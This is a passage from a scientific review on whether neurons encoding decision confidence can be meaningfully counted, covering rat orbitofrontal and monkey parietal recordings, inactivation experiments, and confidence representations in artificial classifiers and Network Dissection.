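A harder problem is that the reward a rat should expect in this task is proportional to its confidence, because every correct choice brings the same size of reward. A neuron that tracked expected reward and had nothing to do with judging decisions would therefore show the same opposite dependence on difficulty for right and wrong choices. Recording more neurons in this task would not show which of the two quantities they track.

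The variance of the outcome is another candidate. If a reward of fixed size arrives with probability C, its variance is proportional to C(1 − C). When a rat chooses the likelier of two options, its confidence lies between 0.5 and 1, and C(1 − C) falls from 0.25 to 0 as confidence rises over that range. A neuron that responded to variance would therefore look exactly like one that responded to low confidence. To separate them, an experimenter would need trials in which the rat expects a reward with a probability below one half, where variance falls as reward becomes less likely.

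In a review, Mainen and Kepecs (2009) wrote that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode the variance of the expected outcome as well as its mean, which they took as consistent with a probabilistic population code for outcomes. AZoLifeSciences' *Rat Study Reveals Orbitofrontal Cortex Cells That Power Learning Under Uncertainty* (2025) describes cells in this region that are most active when the outcome of a decision is uncertain, which the researchers connect with learning and mental flexibility. Such cells might pass a test for low confidence even if they encode only outcome uncertainty. Experiments that vary confidence and outcome uncertainty separately are needed to tell whether the cells encode confidence.

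### From smell to hearing

If a neuron's response represents confidence, it shouldn't depend on which sense supplied the evidence. Masset, Ott and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior- And Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, tested this by having rats make choices from smells or from sounds. Single neurons encoded confidence in both cases. Their activity also predicted both how long the rat would wait on that trial and how it would adjust its choices on later trials.

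This greatly narrows the possible explanations. A neuron that responds to a particular odour, or to the difficulty of telling two odours apart, would not be expected to track confidence about sounds. A neuron that only prepares the rat to leave the port might predict waiting, but it would be surprising if it also predicted changes in later choices. Masset and colleagues explicitly required a confidence signal to match a statistical computation, predict behaviour, and remain the same across sources of information and across uses.

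Finding the same neurons twice also makes a chance result less likely, since only about two or three of 1,000 neurons unrelated to confidence would pass two tests at the 5% level on separate sets of trials. The result is therefore direct evidence of transfer, one of the five senses of "robust", and it comes from individual neurons rather than a readout fitted to the whole population.

Neurons whose tuning transfers between smell and sound could still encode expected reward, however, because a rat can expect water after judging either one well. The transfer also doesn't show how far the tuning extends beyond such tasks. *Persistence of neural tuning dynamics in rat orbitofrontal cortex* (2024), a conference abstract, still called it unclear whether the tuning of these neurons is specific to one behavioural context. It described a study designed to follow neurons through two related but distinct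 decision tasks.

### Silencing the region

The results so far show that the neurons follow confidence. To test whether the rat needs the orbitofrontal cortex, Lak and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into that region on both sides of the brain. They compared these sessions with sessions in which the rats received salt water or no injection. Nine rats had implants, and the main analysis used the four whose implants turned out to be in the right place.

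The rats chose as accurately as before. On average they also waited as long as before, although one of the four differed from its own control sessions. But the link between waiting and being right weakened. The rats gave up sooner after correct choices and held on longer after wrong ones. Under normal conditions, choices followed by long waits were clearly more accurate than choices followed by short ones, and under muscimol this difference almost disappeared. Lak and colleagues also calculated a rescaled AUROC, which measures how well the waits separated correct from wrong choices, and found that it fell in all four rats.

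That combination is hard to explain as general damage. A less motivated rat should wait less on every trial, and a rat with a disturbed sense of time should change its average wait. In two rats whose implants were misplaced near the piriform cortex, which processes smells, muscimol reduced choice accuracy. In three others, whose implants were too far to the side, the drug affected neither accuracy nor the pattern of waiting. The groups are small, but the contrast suggests that the drug's effect depended on the region it reached.

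*Serotonergic projections to the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortices differentially modulate waiting for future rewards* reports that stimulating serotonin-releasing fibres in the orbitofrontal cortex with light made animals wait longer for a reward. In its model, serotonin signals the prior probability that a reward will come. The average wait can therefore change without any change in how well the animal judges its own choices, which is why it matters that the average stayed the same in Lak's rats.

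The experiment shows that the rat uses something in the orbitofrontal cortex to match how long it waits to its confidence, but not that it uses the labelled neurons. Muscimol silences every neuron it reaches, including those that respond to reward size or to the choice and those that pass no test. Suppose 200 of 1,000 neurons in the region are labelled for confidence. Silencing all 1,000 would have the same effect whether the rat relied on those 200, on weak signals spread across the other 800, or on both. A fair test of the label would silence only the 200 and compare the effect with that of silencing 200 others.

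We also learn almost nothing about redundancy inside the region by silencing all of it. To measure redundancy, we would have to silence a tenth of the neurons, then a quarter, then half, and see how much the waiting behaviour declines at each step.

Lak and colleagues leave open where the signal comes from, but they think the brain probably computes choice and confidence together in regions that handle perception, then relays confidence to the orbitofrontal cortex. If so, damage to that shared input may affect all the confidence neurons in the region. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, found some evidence for an earlier source in monkeys, whose parietal neurons that help to form the choice also carry information about accuracy.

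### More than one region

Rats also have confidence neurons outside the orbitofrontal cortex. Costa recorded from the ventral striatum, a deeper region involved in evaluating outcomes, and found cells whose activity tracked confidence and waiting time soon after the choice. Counting only orbitofrontal neurons therefore misses some of the brain's confidence neurons.

Stolyarova, Rakhshan and colleagues (2019), in *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*, tested two further regions. Rats judged visual stimuli and then waited for a reward. The researchers inhibited each region using chemogenetics, which gives neurons an engineered receptor so that a drug can inhibit them. Inhibiting the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline of the frontal lobe, made waiting times insensitive to the stimulus features that normally affect confidence.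 Inhibiting the basolateral amygdala, which helps animals learn what is rewarding, shortened waits overall. Only the effect in the cingulate cortex resembles what muscimol did in the orbitofrontal cortex. Both regions also contributed to how confidence improved later learning, so the amygdala seems to contribute more to using confidence than to calculating it.

Rats have confidence neurons in several regions, but in Lak's experiment the ventral striatum and the cingulate cortex didn't make up for the loss of the orbitofrontal cortex, at least not within a single session. This was true even though the drug had not been injected into them. Perhaps they receive their confidence signal from the orbitofrontal cortex and lost it too. Or perhaps each region does a different part of the job, such as estimating confidence, weighing it against the downside of waiting, or deciding when to leave.

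Some neurons that appear to track confidence may belong to the last of these jobs. A project report from the German research funder DFG describes recordings in the same circuit from inhibitory neurons that contain the protein parvalbumin. Many of them became active just as the rats gave up waiting, and their activity predicted the decision to leave. Because unsure rats leave sooner, a test that counted spikes over several seconds might classify these neurons as signaling low confidence, although their timing suggests something closer to a signal for leaving.

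### Separate types or a continuum

Neurons that respond to confidence are dedicated to it only if they respond to little else. Hirokawa, Vaughan and Kepecs argue in *Categorical representations of decision-variables in orbitofrontal cortex* that this region is organized that way. They gave rats a more complicated task that combined a perceptual judgement with differences in reward, which helps to separate confidence from the value of the expected outcome. They then grouped the neurons by their responses across task conditions.

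This method treats each neuron's responses in twenty conditions as coordinates, so each neuron is a point in a twenty-dimensional space. Neurons that mix variables at random should form one continuous cloud, while neurons of distinct types should form separate clumps. Hirokawa and colleagues found clumps, which matched the variables in a model of the rats' choices, including reward size, decision confidence and the value that results from combining them. They propose that the neurons form a sparse code, in which each neuron has a narrow role, much as neurons in sensory areas respond to particular features of the world.

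Many grouping methods return groups whether or not any exist. A standard algorithm asked for five groups will divide even a perfectly uniform cloud of points into five. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* (Onken, Xie and colleagues, 2019) introduced a stricter test. It groups the neurons once without reference to the task variables and once by the variable that best explains each neuron's activity, then measures how far the two groupings agree beyond chance. When applied to neurons from the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys, the test supported distinct categories. The variables concerned economic choices rather than confidence, so the support for confidence neurons in rats is indirect.

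Recordings from mice also provide evidence against a random mixture. In *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making*, Yang, Tipparaju and colleagues (2022) analysed 20,000 neurons in a frontal area that controls movement. They found typical response profiles that recurred across mice, with distinct populations for the stimulus, the choice and the action. This is much stronger evidence of structure than a few hundred neurons could provide, but it comes from a different brain area and species, and the populations were not labelled for confidence.

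The contrary evidence comes from the rat lateral orbitofrontal cortex itself. In *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards*, rats chose between options that differed in reward size and probability. The neurons fell into five groups, whether the researchers sorted them by the time course of their firing or by their responses to task features. But neurons in all five groups carried information about past rewards, the choice and the receipt of a reward. According to the paper's published reviews, two of the groups contained many of the same cells under both methods, which suggests that membership of the other groups depended more on the sorting method.

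These findings conflict less than they first appear to, because a neuron can belong to a distinct type without being dedicated to one variable. Suppose every neuron in a region is driven 80% by confidence and 20% by reward size, or the other way round. A good clustering method will find two distinct types, but no neuron is dedicated to either variable. Hirokawa and colleagues make a good case that responses in the orbitofrontal cortex aren't mixed at random. Showing that a confidence neuron does little besides represent confidence is harder and requires tests with many variables.

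The choice of model can also determine in advance whether neurons look dedicated to one variable. In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) revisited their earlier study in mice, which had assigned exactly one variable to each neuron. This time they used LASSO regression, which explains each neuron's activity with as few variables as it can but allows more than one. Their conclusions about how the cortical layers differ in function did not depend on the original assumption. This supports their account of the circuit, but it also means that a result can hold for the population without showing that each neuron encodes only one variable. *Multi-level encoding of reward, effort and choice across the frontal cortex* similarly models the firing of each neuron recorded in several frontal and deeper areas in rats as a weighted sum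 of reward, effort and choice. One can count the neurons with a large weight for one variable, but the model has no boundary between neurons that represent the variable and neurons that don't.

This is part of a wider disagreement about what the basic unit of explanation in the brain should be. Ebitz and Hayden (2021) describe a "population doctrine" that is catching up with the older practice of explaining behaviour through single neurons. Christensen, Ott and Kepecs (2022), in *Cognition and the single neuron*, compare two seemingly incompatible approaches to the frontal cortex. One looks for types of cell, and the other assumes that each neuron responds to an arbitrary mixture of variables. Counting confidence neurons makes sense if they are a distinct type, but if neurons respond to arbitrary mixtures, the count depends mostly on the researcher's threshold for including a neuron.

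### What a share of neurons depends on

The percentage of orbitofrontal neurons reported to encode confidence can depend on the experiment as well as on the rat. Suppose a team records 1,000 neurons, of which 200 respond to confidence. Before the outcome, these 200 fire on average 12 times a second if the choice was wrong and 10 times a second if it was correct. The other 800 don't respond to confidence. Each neuron's spike count varies as if spikes came at random moments, and the team tests whether each neuron's counts differ between correct and wrong trials.

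| Counting window | Trials of each kind | Significance level | Neurons labelled | Of which labelled by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 20 | 1% | 30 | 8 |
| 0.5 seconds | 20 | 5% | 94 | 40 |
| 0.5 seconds | 80 | 5% | 194 | 40 |
| 2 seconds | 20 | 5% | 194 | 40 |
| 2 seconds | 80 | 5% | 240 | 40 |

The reported share of neurons dedicated to confidence ranges from 3% to 24%, even though the neurons are the same throughout. A stricter significance level removes most of the neurons labelled by chance, but also most of those labelled correctly. Using four times as many trials, or a time window four times as long, roughly doubles the number of neurons labelled.

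A test of transfer would require each neuron to pass for both smell and hearing, which changes the number again. With the half-second window, 20 trials of each kind and a 5% significance level for each sense, about 17 neurons would pass both tests, and 15 of them would actually carry the signal. I would trust these labels far more than those of the original 94, but 17 is a poor estimate of the 200 neurons that carry the signal.

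The number of trials is a serious limit because the most informative trials are the rarest. Confidence differs most clearly from difficulty when a rat gets an easy mixture wrong. In the model with σ = 15, that happens on 2.3% of 80:20 trials, so a rat would have to complete about 880 of them to make 20 errors. A better-trained rat makes even fewer errors, so the share of neurons that pass a strict test for confidence could fall as the rat improves, simply because there are fewer errors to analyze.

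A longer window, such as two seconds after the rat reaches the port, would mix anticipation of the reward with the response to drinking it. In Lak's task, the rat would already have its water by then on about 63% of rewarded trials, so neurons that respond to water would appear to separate correct choices from wrong ones. The team could restrict the analysis to trials without water, but only 10–15% of correct choices go unrewarded. Some of the less confident rats will also have left by the end of a long window, so neurons involved in movement may pass the test as well.

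These choices don't change how well the rat's brain could read confidence from the population. To measure that, researchers have to record many neurons at the same time. The 2024 conference abstract describes recordings made over consecutive sessions with Neuropixels probes, thin electrodes with hundreds of recording sites. With such recordings, a team could fit a readout to ten neurons and then to a hundred, with and without the labelled ones, and measure how much each group improves predictions of whether the rat is right.

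## Monkey parietal cortex: confidence in differences between neurons

Researchers who study monkeys have mostly started with neurons that seem to help form a choice and asked whether those neurons also represent confidence in that choice. Much of this work concerns the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region toward the back of the brain that is active when a monkey plans to move its eyes to a particular place. Each LIP neuron has a response field, the part of the visual scene for which it fires.

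### A safe option

In *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, Kiani and Shadlen (2009) trained two monkeys to watch a patch of moving dots. Some of the dots drifted together in one of two opposite directions while the rest moved at random, and the monkey reported the direction by looking at one of two targets. The researchers made the task harder by letting fewer dots drift together or showing all the dots more briefly. The monkey got a drink for a correct answer, and a short time-out with no drink for a wrong one.

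On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots had vanished. The monkey always got a drink for looking at it, about 80% as large as the one for a correct answer. If we ignore the time-out, a monkey trying to drink as much as possible should take this safe option whenever its chance of being right is below 80%. Because the monkey didn't know in advance whether the option would appear, it had to judge the direction on every trial.

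The monkeys took the safe option more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they turned it down, they were more accurate than on equally difficult trials without that option. The same was true when the researchers repeated identical patterns of dots, so the monkeys must have been using some internal signal that varied from trial to trial, not only the difficulty of the stimulus.

Kiani and Shadlen recorded 70 LIP neurons, one at a time, with one of the two direction targets in each neuron's response field. A typical neuron fired strongly when the monkey was going to choose that target and weakly when the monkey was going to choose the opposite one. On trials where the monkey later took the safe option, the firing was in between, even before that option appeared.

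The firing in these trials varied significantly less from trial to trial than it would have if the monkey had settled on one direction in half of them and on the other direction in the rest. This suggests that the intermediate average was not just a mixture of high and low firing. After the researchers subtracted the average response to each motion strength and direction, the neurons' remaining random fluctuations still helped to predict whether the monkey would opt out. This rules out the explanation that difficulty separately affected both the firing and the decision to opt out.

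In the proposed mechanism, LIP neurons add up the evidence for one direction over the other, and the sign of the total determines the choice. The size of the total and the time taken to reach it both indicate how likely the choice is to be right. Time matters because a total that took long to build up probably came from weak motion. Kiani and Shadlen fitted a model with three adjustable numbers to the monkeys' other behaviour, and it predicted how accurate the monkeys would be after declining the safe option (R² = 0.95). On this account, the brain needs no separate group of confidence cells to decide when to opt out.

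The researchers also looked at neurons that one might expect to specialize in opting out. For 19 neurons, they placed the safe target in the response field and the direction targets outside it. These neurons carried no detectable information about whether the monkey would choose the safe target until that target appeared.

Such results make confidence neurons harder to count. Suppose a neuron fires 30 times a second when the monkey is sure that the dots are moving toward the neuron's target, 10 times when the monkey is sure they are moving the opposite way, and 20 times when the monkey is unsure. If both directions are equally common, the neuron's average on sure trials is 20, the same as on unsure trials, so a test that compares the two averages will find no difference. A researcher who analyzes only trials with motion toward the neuron's target will conclude that the neuron fires more when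 the monkey is confident, while one who analyzes only the other trials will conclude that it fires less.

### An average that hides the signal

Kiani and Shadlen had to combine neurons recorded on different days. Zylberberg and Shadlen analysed eight sessions with two monkeys, in which thin probes recorded 54 to 203 LIP neurons at once. These monkeys also judged moving dots, but they could answer as soon as they were ready, and they had no safe option.

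The analysis used only neurons that had remained active in a separate task while the monkey planned an eye movement to a target on the opposite side from the recording site. There were 152 of these among the 1,084 recorded, or 19 per session on average. For each session, Zylberberg and Shadlen fitted a linear probe to predict whether a choice was correct:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

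Here p is the predicted chance that the choice was correct, sᵢ is the number of spikes from neuron i, rescaled to a common range, and b and the weights w are fitted. They counted spikes in the 100 milliseconds ending 50 milliseconds before the monkey moved its eyes. They fitted the weights on 90% of the trials and predicted the remaining 10%, repeating until every trial had a prediction.

For choices of the target in the neurons' response fields, the probe's predictions had an AUROC of 0.72. A readout based on eye position reached only 0.57, even though it included where the eyes landed, so small differences in eye movements are unlikely to explain the result. The probe's predictions were useful but far from perfect, and part of their success comes from motion strength, because weak motion causes more errors. But at the same motion strength, the probe's estimates were higher for correct than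 for wrong choices, as expected if it tracks more than difficulty.

This was surprising because the average activity of these neurons reaches about the same level just before the monkey chooses their target, regardless of the motion's strength or the decision's speed. Many models describe a decision as a race between two running totals, one for each option, which ends when either total reaches a fixed bound. The winning total is then the same on every trial, so it can't indicate how likely the choice is to be right. In these models, confidence has to come from how far behind the losing total is.

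Zylberberg and Shadlen could test this because the neurons they analysed represent the winning total when the monkey chooses their target and the losing total when it chooses the other target. The losing total should have been more informative about accuracy, but the neurons predicted accuracy better when they represented the winning total.

### Two numbers per trial

This is because the neurons differ in ways that cancel out in the average. Zylberberg and Shadlen measured how each neuron's firing just before the eye movement depended on motion strength, decision time and choice, then sorted the neurons into three clusters.

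| Cluster | Firing just before the monkey chooses the neurons' target | Useful for predicting accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Higher after strong motion and fast decisions | Yes |
| 2 | About the same whatever the motion strength or decision time | Much less |
| 3 | Higher after slow decisions, and when the motion was weak | Yes, the most |

For example, a neuron from cluster 1 might fire 24 times a second on an easy trial while one from cluster 3 fires 16 times, with the rates reversed on a hard trial. Their average rate is 20 on both trials, but the first neuron's rate minus the second's is +8 on the easy trial and −8 on the hard one. Taking the difference also cancels noise that the two neurons share, as in any population with opposite tuning.

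In the recordings, choices were more often correct when cluster 1 was more active and cluster 3 less active. A readout that used only each cluster's average activity was not detectably worse than one that used every neuron separately. Two numbers per trial therefore captured most of the information about accuracy. Monsalve-Mercado and Miller, in *The geometry of the neural state space of decisions*, found a similarly simple structure in LIP activity during a dots task of this kind. During a decision, the activity stayed close to a two-dimensional surface, with fast and slow decisions separated along one of the dimensions.

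Zylberberg and Shadlen explicitly decline to treat the clusters as cell types. They chose three clusters for convenience, and the underlying measurements vary continuously from neuron to neuron. When they sorted the neurons separately using odd-numbered and even-numbered trials, 89% landed in the same cluster both times, but this shows only that each neuron has a stable position on the continuum. The clusters also responded alike in two simpler tasks, in which the monkeys remembered a location or watched the dots without making a choice.

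The neurons may differ in how long they retain evidence. About half the trials included brief pulses of extra motion. The effect of a pulse faded almost at once in cluster 1, lasted longer in cluster 2 and did not fade in cluster 3. Fluctuations in cluster 1 also predicted later fluctuations in the other two clusters. Cluster 1 may therefore represent momentary evidence, while the others accumulate it over different lengths of time. If so, the population represents confidence because it contains neurons at several stages of making a choice.

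### Choice and accuracy use different weights

The same neurons predicted which target the monkey would choose with an AUROC of 0.96, but the best weights for this were quite different from the best weights for predicting accuracy. We can picture each set of weights as an arrow in a space with one axis per neuron. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The absolute cosine between the choice weights and the accuracy weights averaged 0.25, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. Two random arrows in 19 dimensions would average about 0.18, so the two sets of weights were barely more alike than unrelated ones. When Zylberberg and Shadlen predicted accuracy from activity along the choice direction, the AUROC fell to 0.57.

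The same neurons can carry both choice and confidence, as the imaginary pair shows. If both neurons fire less when the monkey chooses the opposite target, we can read the choice from their sum and the probability that it is right from their difference. The weights for the sum, (1, 1), are perpendicular to those for the difference, (1, −1), yet both neurons contribute equally to each readout.

In the real data, cluster 2 was better at predicting the choice and worse at predicting accuracy, so the neurons did not contribute equally. But all three clusters distinguished between the choices, and the plain average of all the neurons predicted the choice as well as cluster 2 did. Zylberberg and Shadlen therefore think all these neurons inform the choice.

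### What a count would have found

Zylberberg and Shadlen did not count confidence neurons, and it is hard to say what the right count would have been. Averaging the neurons first would have revealed little sign of confidence. A test for neurons that fire more before correct choices would have found mainly members of cluster 1 and missed cluster 3, which was the most informative about accuracy. A test for neurons that fire either more or less before correct choices would have found neurons from both clusters.

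A strict search for dedicated confidence units might have found none, because neurons in cluster 1 respond to both motion strength and the choice, and those in cluster 3 respond to both elapsed time and the choice. A researcher could reasonably have called them "motion neurons" and "timing neurons" instead.

Any count would also depend on the threshold. Zylberberg and Shadlen report a coefficient for each neuron that measures how strongly its firing depended on motion strength when the monkey chose the neuron's target. A coefficient of 1 means going from completely random to completely coherent motion would raise the neuron's firing by one standard deviation. The coefficients roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of −0.17 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so we can estimate how many of the 152 neurons would pass different thresholds.

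| Cut-off for the coefficient, in either direction | Neurons that pass |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 103 |
| 1 | 62 |
| 2 | 15 |

The curve has no gap that would make one cut-off more natural than another. The percentage also depends on the denominator chosen, since 62 neurons are 41% of those analysed but under 6% of those recorded. The AUROC of the full readout is 0.72 whichever cut-off and denominator are used.

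The test that worked well for rats, which looks for lower confidence in wrong choices as the stimulus gets easier, could mislead here too. Zylberberg and Shadlen compared their signal from monkeys' neurons with the confidence reports of people who had performed a similar dots task. Both the people's confidence and the neural signal increased with stronger motion, even when the choice was wrong. This may be because stronger motion produces faster decisions, and people take speed as a sign of being right. A researcher who required confidence to fall on easy errors would have rejected a signal that closely resembles human confidence.

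### Bets, rewards and eye movements

The monkeys in these recordings never reported their confidence, so Zylberberg and Shadlen could not check whether the signal matched a monkey's confidence on a given trial. They relied instead on its similarity to human confidence reports, which also fell as decisions took longer. In older recordings from two other monkeys, the signal was higher when the monkey chose the direction that had been more common in that block of trials, as confidence should be, because prior odds affect the chance of being right.

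Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch, in *Neural basis of concurrent deliberation toward a choice and degree of confidence*, did obtain a confidence report on every trial. Their two monkeys saw four targets, a high bet and a low bet for each direction of motion, and gave the answer and the bet with one eye movement. A correct high bet earned more juice than a correct low bet, but a wrong high bet led to a delay of two to three seconds. The monkeys were more sensitive to the direction when they bet high, so the bets reflected confidence.

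Across 407 LIP neurons, signals for the choice and for the bet varied together and developed at almost the same time. A model that accumulates evidence for both at once also fitted the monkeys' behaviour better than one that settles the choice first. This is good evidence that confidence begins to form before the choice is complete. Yeung and Summerfield had argued that processing after the choice is also crucial, because people sometimes change their minds once they have started to respond. The two views are compatible, since an early estimate of confidence can change later.

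However, asking for a bet creates a different problem. The high and low bets were in different places, and LIP neurons respond to planned eye movements, so a neuron that predicts the bet may just be helping to plan where to look. Zylberberg and Shadlen avoided this by not asking for a bet. Because the two designs have different weaknesses, their agreement is more convincing than either result alone.

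Neither design fully separates confidence from expected reward. *Integration of Sensory and Reward Information during Perceptual Decision-Making* reports that LIP neurons combine evidence about motion with information about rewards. Kiani and Shadlen replied that the average payoff from choosing a direction rises with motion strength, but that when the monkey went on to decline the safe option, firing before that option appeared hardly depended on motion strength. They accepted, however, that the payoff a monkey itself expects on a given trial is equivalent to its certainty. Separating the two would require rewards that vary independently of accuracy. Zylberberg and Shadlen cite recordings from the caudate nucleus and the frontal eye field that found signals for both.

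### Silencing parietal cortex

Zylberberg and Shadlen acknowledge that their results can't settle whether the monkey uses the confidence information in LIP. They point out that other brain areas could easily compute a weighted sum, and that LIP neurons are sending out important information at that moment, such as where to move the eyes. This makes it plausible that the brain reads confidence from LIP, but the brain doesn't necessarily use every signal it could easily read.

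Experiments on choices show how large the gap can be. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (2016), Katz, Yates and colleagues compared LIP with MT, a visual area that responds to motion. They first measured how well each neuron's firing predicted the monkey's choice when the stimulus was the same. The average AUROC was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT. They then silenced part of each area with muscimol, the drug used on the rats, and confirmed with electrodes that the neurons had stopped firing.

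Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant. Yet more neurons predicted the monkeys' choices in LIP than in MT, and they predicted them better.

In another task, where the monkeys could freely choose between two remembered targets, the drug did make them choose the one on the affected side less often. Katz and colleagues also considered whether the LIP on the other side of the brain had taken over, so they placed both targets on the affected side to make the monkeys rely on the silenced area as much as possible. They still saw no clear change.

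Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022) by silencing about 1.5 times as much tissue and following the effect from trial to trial. Two of their four monkeys judged moving dots and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first hundred trials after the area was silent, all four made fewer choices toward the affected side. In sessions with a clear initial bias, the monkeys were right only about 60% of the time when the evidence favoured that side, compared with 80–100% for the other side. The bias had almost disappeared after 500 trials, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys given muscimol, the bias was also weaker in later sessions.

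Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that other neurons compensated for the loss, possibly in the spared part of LIP, in LIP on the other side of the brain or in frontal areas with similar responses. They suspect that Katz and colleagues silenced only some of the relevant neurons, which would have made the effect smaller and compensation faster. Katz and colleagues had looked for signs of compensation and found none, but a small effect that fades quickly would be easy to miss. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch cite four studies that support a causal role for LIP in such decisions and one, by Katz and colleagues, that found no effect. LIP probably contributes to these choices normally, but monkeys can soon manage without much of it.

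The monkeys' resistance to damage may have come largely from neurons outside LIP, which a count of LIP neurons would not include. Such a count also wouldn't measure how quickly the rest of the brain can adapt, which seems to have mattered more than how many spare neurons were ready at the start.

These experiments measured choices, not confidence. They offered the monkeys no safe option or bet, so they could have missed a large loss in a monkey's ability to judge its own accuracy. Such a loss is possible, since the rats with a silenced orbitofrontal cortex chose as accurately as before, but their waiting times became a poor guide to whether they were right. Testing for it in monkeys would require silencing LIP while the animals place bets, and analyzing the first hundred trials separately.

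*Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* comes closer, although it concerns MT rather than parietal cortex. Monkeys performed the dots task with a safe option while a laser suppressed a cluster of MT neurons on half of the trials. This biased both their choices and their confidence, but again only temporarily. MT supplies the evidence about motion, so the result fits the idea that choice and confidence draw on the same evidence, but it doesn't show which neurons turn that evidence into confidence.

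### The same code in an artificial network

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network and know exactly what its training rewarded. In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) trained networks to classify images and estimate the probability that each answer was correct. In another version, the networks judged the orientation of a pattern and could opt out for a small guaranteed reward, much like Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys.

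Webb and colleagues examined the last layer before the outputs in networks that had learned to distinguish two handwritten digits. Two directions accounted for more than 97% of the variance in that layer's activity. Activity along the first predicted which digit the network chose, while activity along the second predicted its confidence and was roughly the absolute value of the first. For example, if activity along the first direction is +3 for a clear "9" and −3 for a clear "3", activity along the second is high for both, and it is low when activity along the first is near zero. The networks had learned to represent the choice by sign and confidence by size, as LIP neurons appear to do.

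Some artificial neurons looked dedicated to one output. In the version with an opt-out, one neuron's activity accounted for 87% of the variance in the opt-out output and 16% in the decision output. Another's accounted for 83% of the variance in the decision output and under 1% in the opt-out output. Webb and colleagues labelled each neuron a decision neuron or a confidence neuron according to which output its activity predicted better. In 97 of 100 networks, the decision neurons behaved like LIP neurons, with intermediate activity on trials where the network opted out.

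But other neurons predicted both outputs moderately well and filled the space between the two groups. Webb and colleagues prefer to describe all the neurons as jointly representing the two directions. A count of confidence neurons in these networks therefore depends on where one divides a continuum, even though training explicitly rewarded good confidence estimates.

Training can also change the accuracy of the networks' confidence while the number of units stays the same. Webb and colleagues compared faint images with little noise to high-contrast images with a lot of noise, adjusted so that the networks classified both equally well. With ordinary training, confidence was 0.05 higher for the high-contrast images, a bias that people share. When only contrast had varied during training, the gap grew to 0.27. When only noise had varied, the networks were more confident about the faint images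 instead.

Damage could also affect confidence and choices differently, even though the two shared units. When Webb and colleagues added noise to the last layer before the outputs, confidence became a worse guide to accuracy, and it worsened more than the choices did. When they instead reduced activity in the first layer to 1% of its normal strength, the networks could still classify many images, but their confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

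### Inhibition between neurons

Maniscalco, Odegaard and colleagues (2021), in *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior*, explain the same bias with a circuit. In the visual cortex, neurons differ in how strongly they are subject to inhibition from neurons with the opposite preference. The model simplifies this into two kinds of unit. Accumulators x₁ and x₂ each add up the evidence for one option and ignore the other. Differencing units subtract one total from the other:

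δ₁ = max(x₁ − x₂ + noise, 0), and the reverse for δ₂.

The model makes its choice when either differencing unit reaches a threshold. The accumulators then run a little longer, and the model takes its confidence from the one that favours the chosen option. Suppose the totals are 30 and 20 on one trial and 60 and 50 on another. The difference is 10 both times, but confidence is twice as high on the second trial. Maniscalco and colleagues found that this model fitted human data on accuracy, response times and confidence better than a version that took confidence from the differencing units.

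If this model is right, some units matter more for confidence than others, but a tuning test would probably not label them as confidence units. An accumulator for leftward motion responds to leftward motion whether or not the observer is about to report confidence. It matters for confidence because of how little inhibition it receives and which later neurons receive its output, and counting tuned cells doesn't measure either property.

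The two explanations of the bias disagree about whether choice and confidence use the same internal quantity. Webb and colleagues' networks produced the bias with one shared quantity, so the bias alone is weak evidence for separate units. Zylberberg and Shadlen's results support one part of the inhibition model, since neurons were more informative about accuracy when they represented the winning option than when they represented the losing one. The results fit less well with another part of the model, in which confidence read at the moment of choice is almost useless and has to improve through further accumulation, because the LIP neurons already predicted accuracy before the monkey moved its eyes. Maniscalco and colleagues' own recordings, from the superior colliculus of a single monkey, were only exploratory. A stronger test would measure how much inhibition each neuron receives and check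 whether the weakly inhibited ones predict a monkey's bets better than the rest.

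## Image and text classifiers: unit counts tested against performance and damage

In artificial networks, researchers could test directly whether labelled units are associated with good performance. Most of the tests used classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs such as photographs or pairs of sentences into a fixed set of classes. The labels were for concepts such as beds or dogs, not for confidence, and the main experiments date from 2017 to 2020, when networks were far smaller than today's language models. But researchers could remove units one at a time and retrain the whole network to make its units more or less specialised, which would be almost impossible with rats or monkeys.

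### How Network Dissection counts detectors

The image classifiers were convolutional networks, which apply small filters at every position in an image. Each filter counts as one unit, and its activity is a map of where in the image it responds. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) labelled such units automatically, using a set of images annotated for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes.

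For each unit, they set a threshold that its activity exceeded at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. They compared the region above this threshold with the region each concept covers, using intersection over union (IoU). This is the score that favoured "pet" over "animal" in the example of the six pictures, here calculated with pixels in place of pictures. If a unit's highest IoU was above 0.04, they called the unit a detector for the concept that gave that score.

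The main measure for comparing networks was the number of different concepts with at least one detector in a layer. Fifty dog detectors add only one to this number, so it reflects the variety of labelled concepts rather than redundancy among detectors.

A cut-off of 0.04 is low. If a unit's active region and a concept each cover 1,000 pixels, they need to overlap by only 77 pixels. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that Bau and colleagues gave no reason for this value, and that only a small fraction of units pass even this low cut-off. The rule can also be too strict. Each unit is active at only 0.5% of positions, so a unit that responded only to a colour covering 20% of all pixels could score at most 0.025 and would fail.

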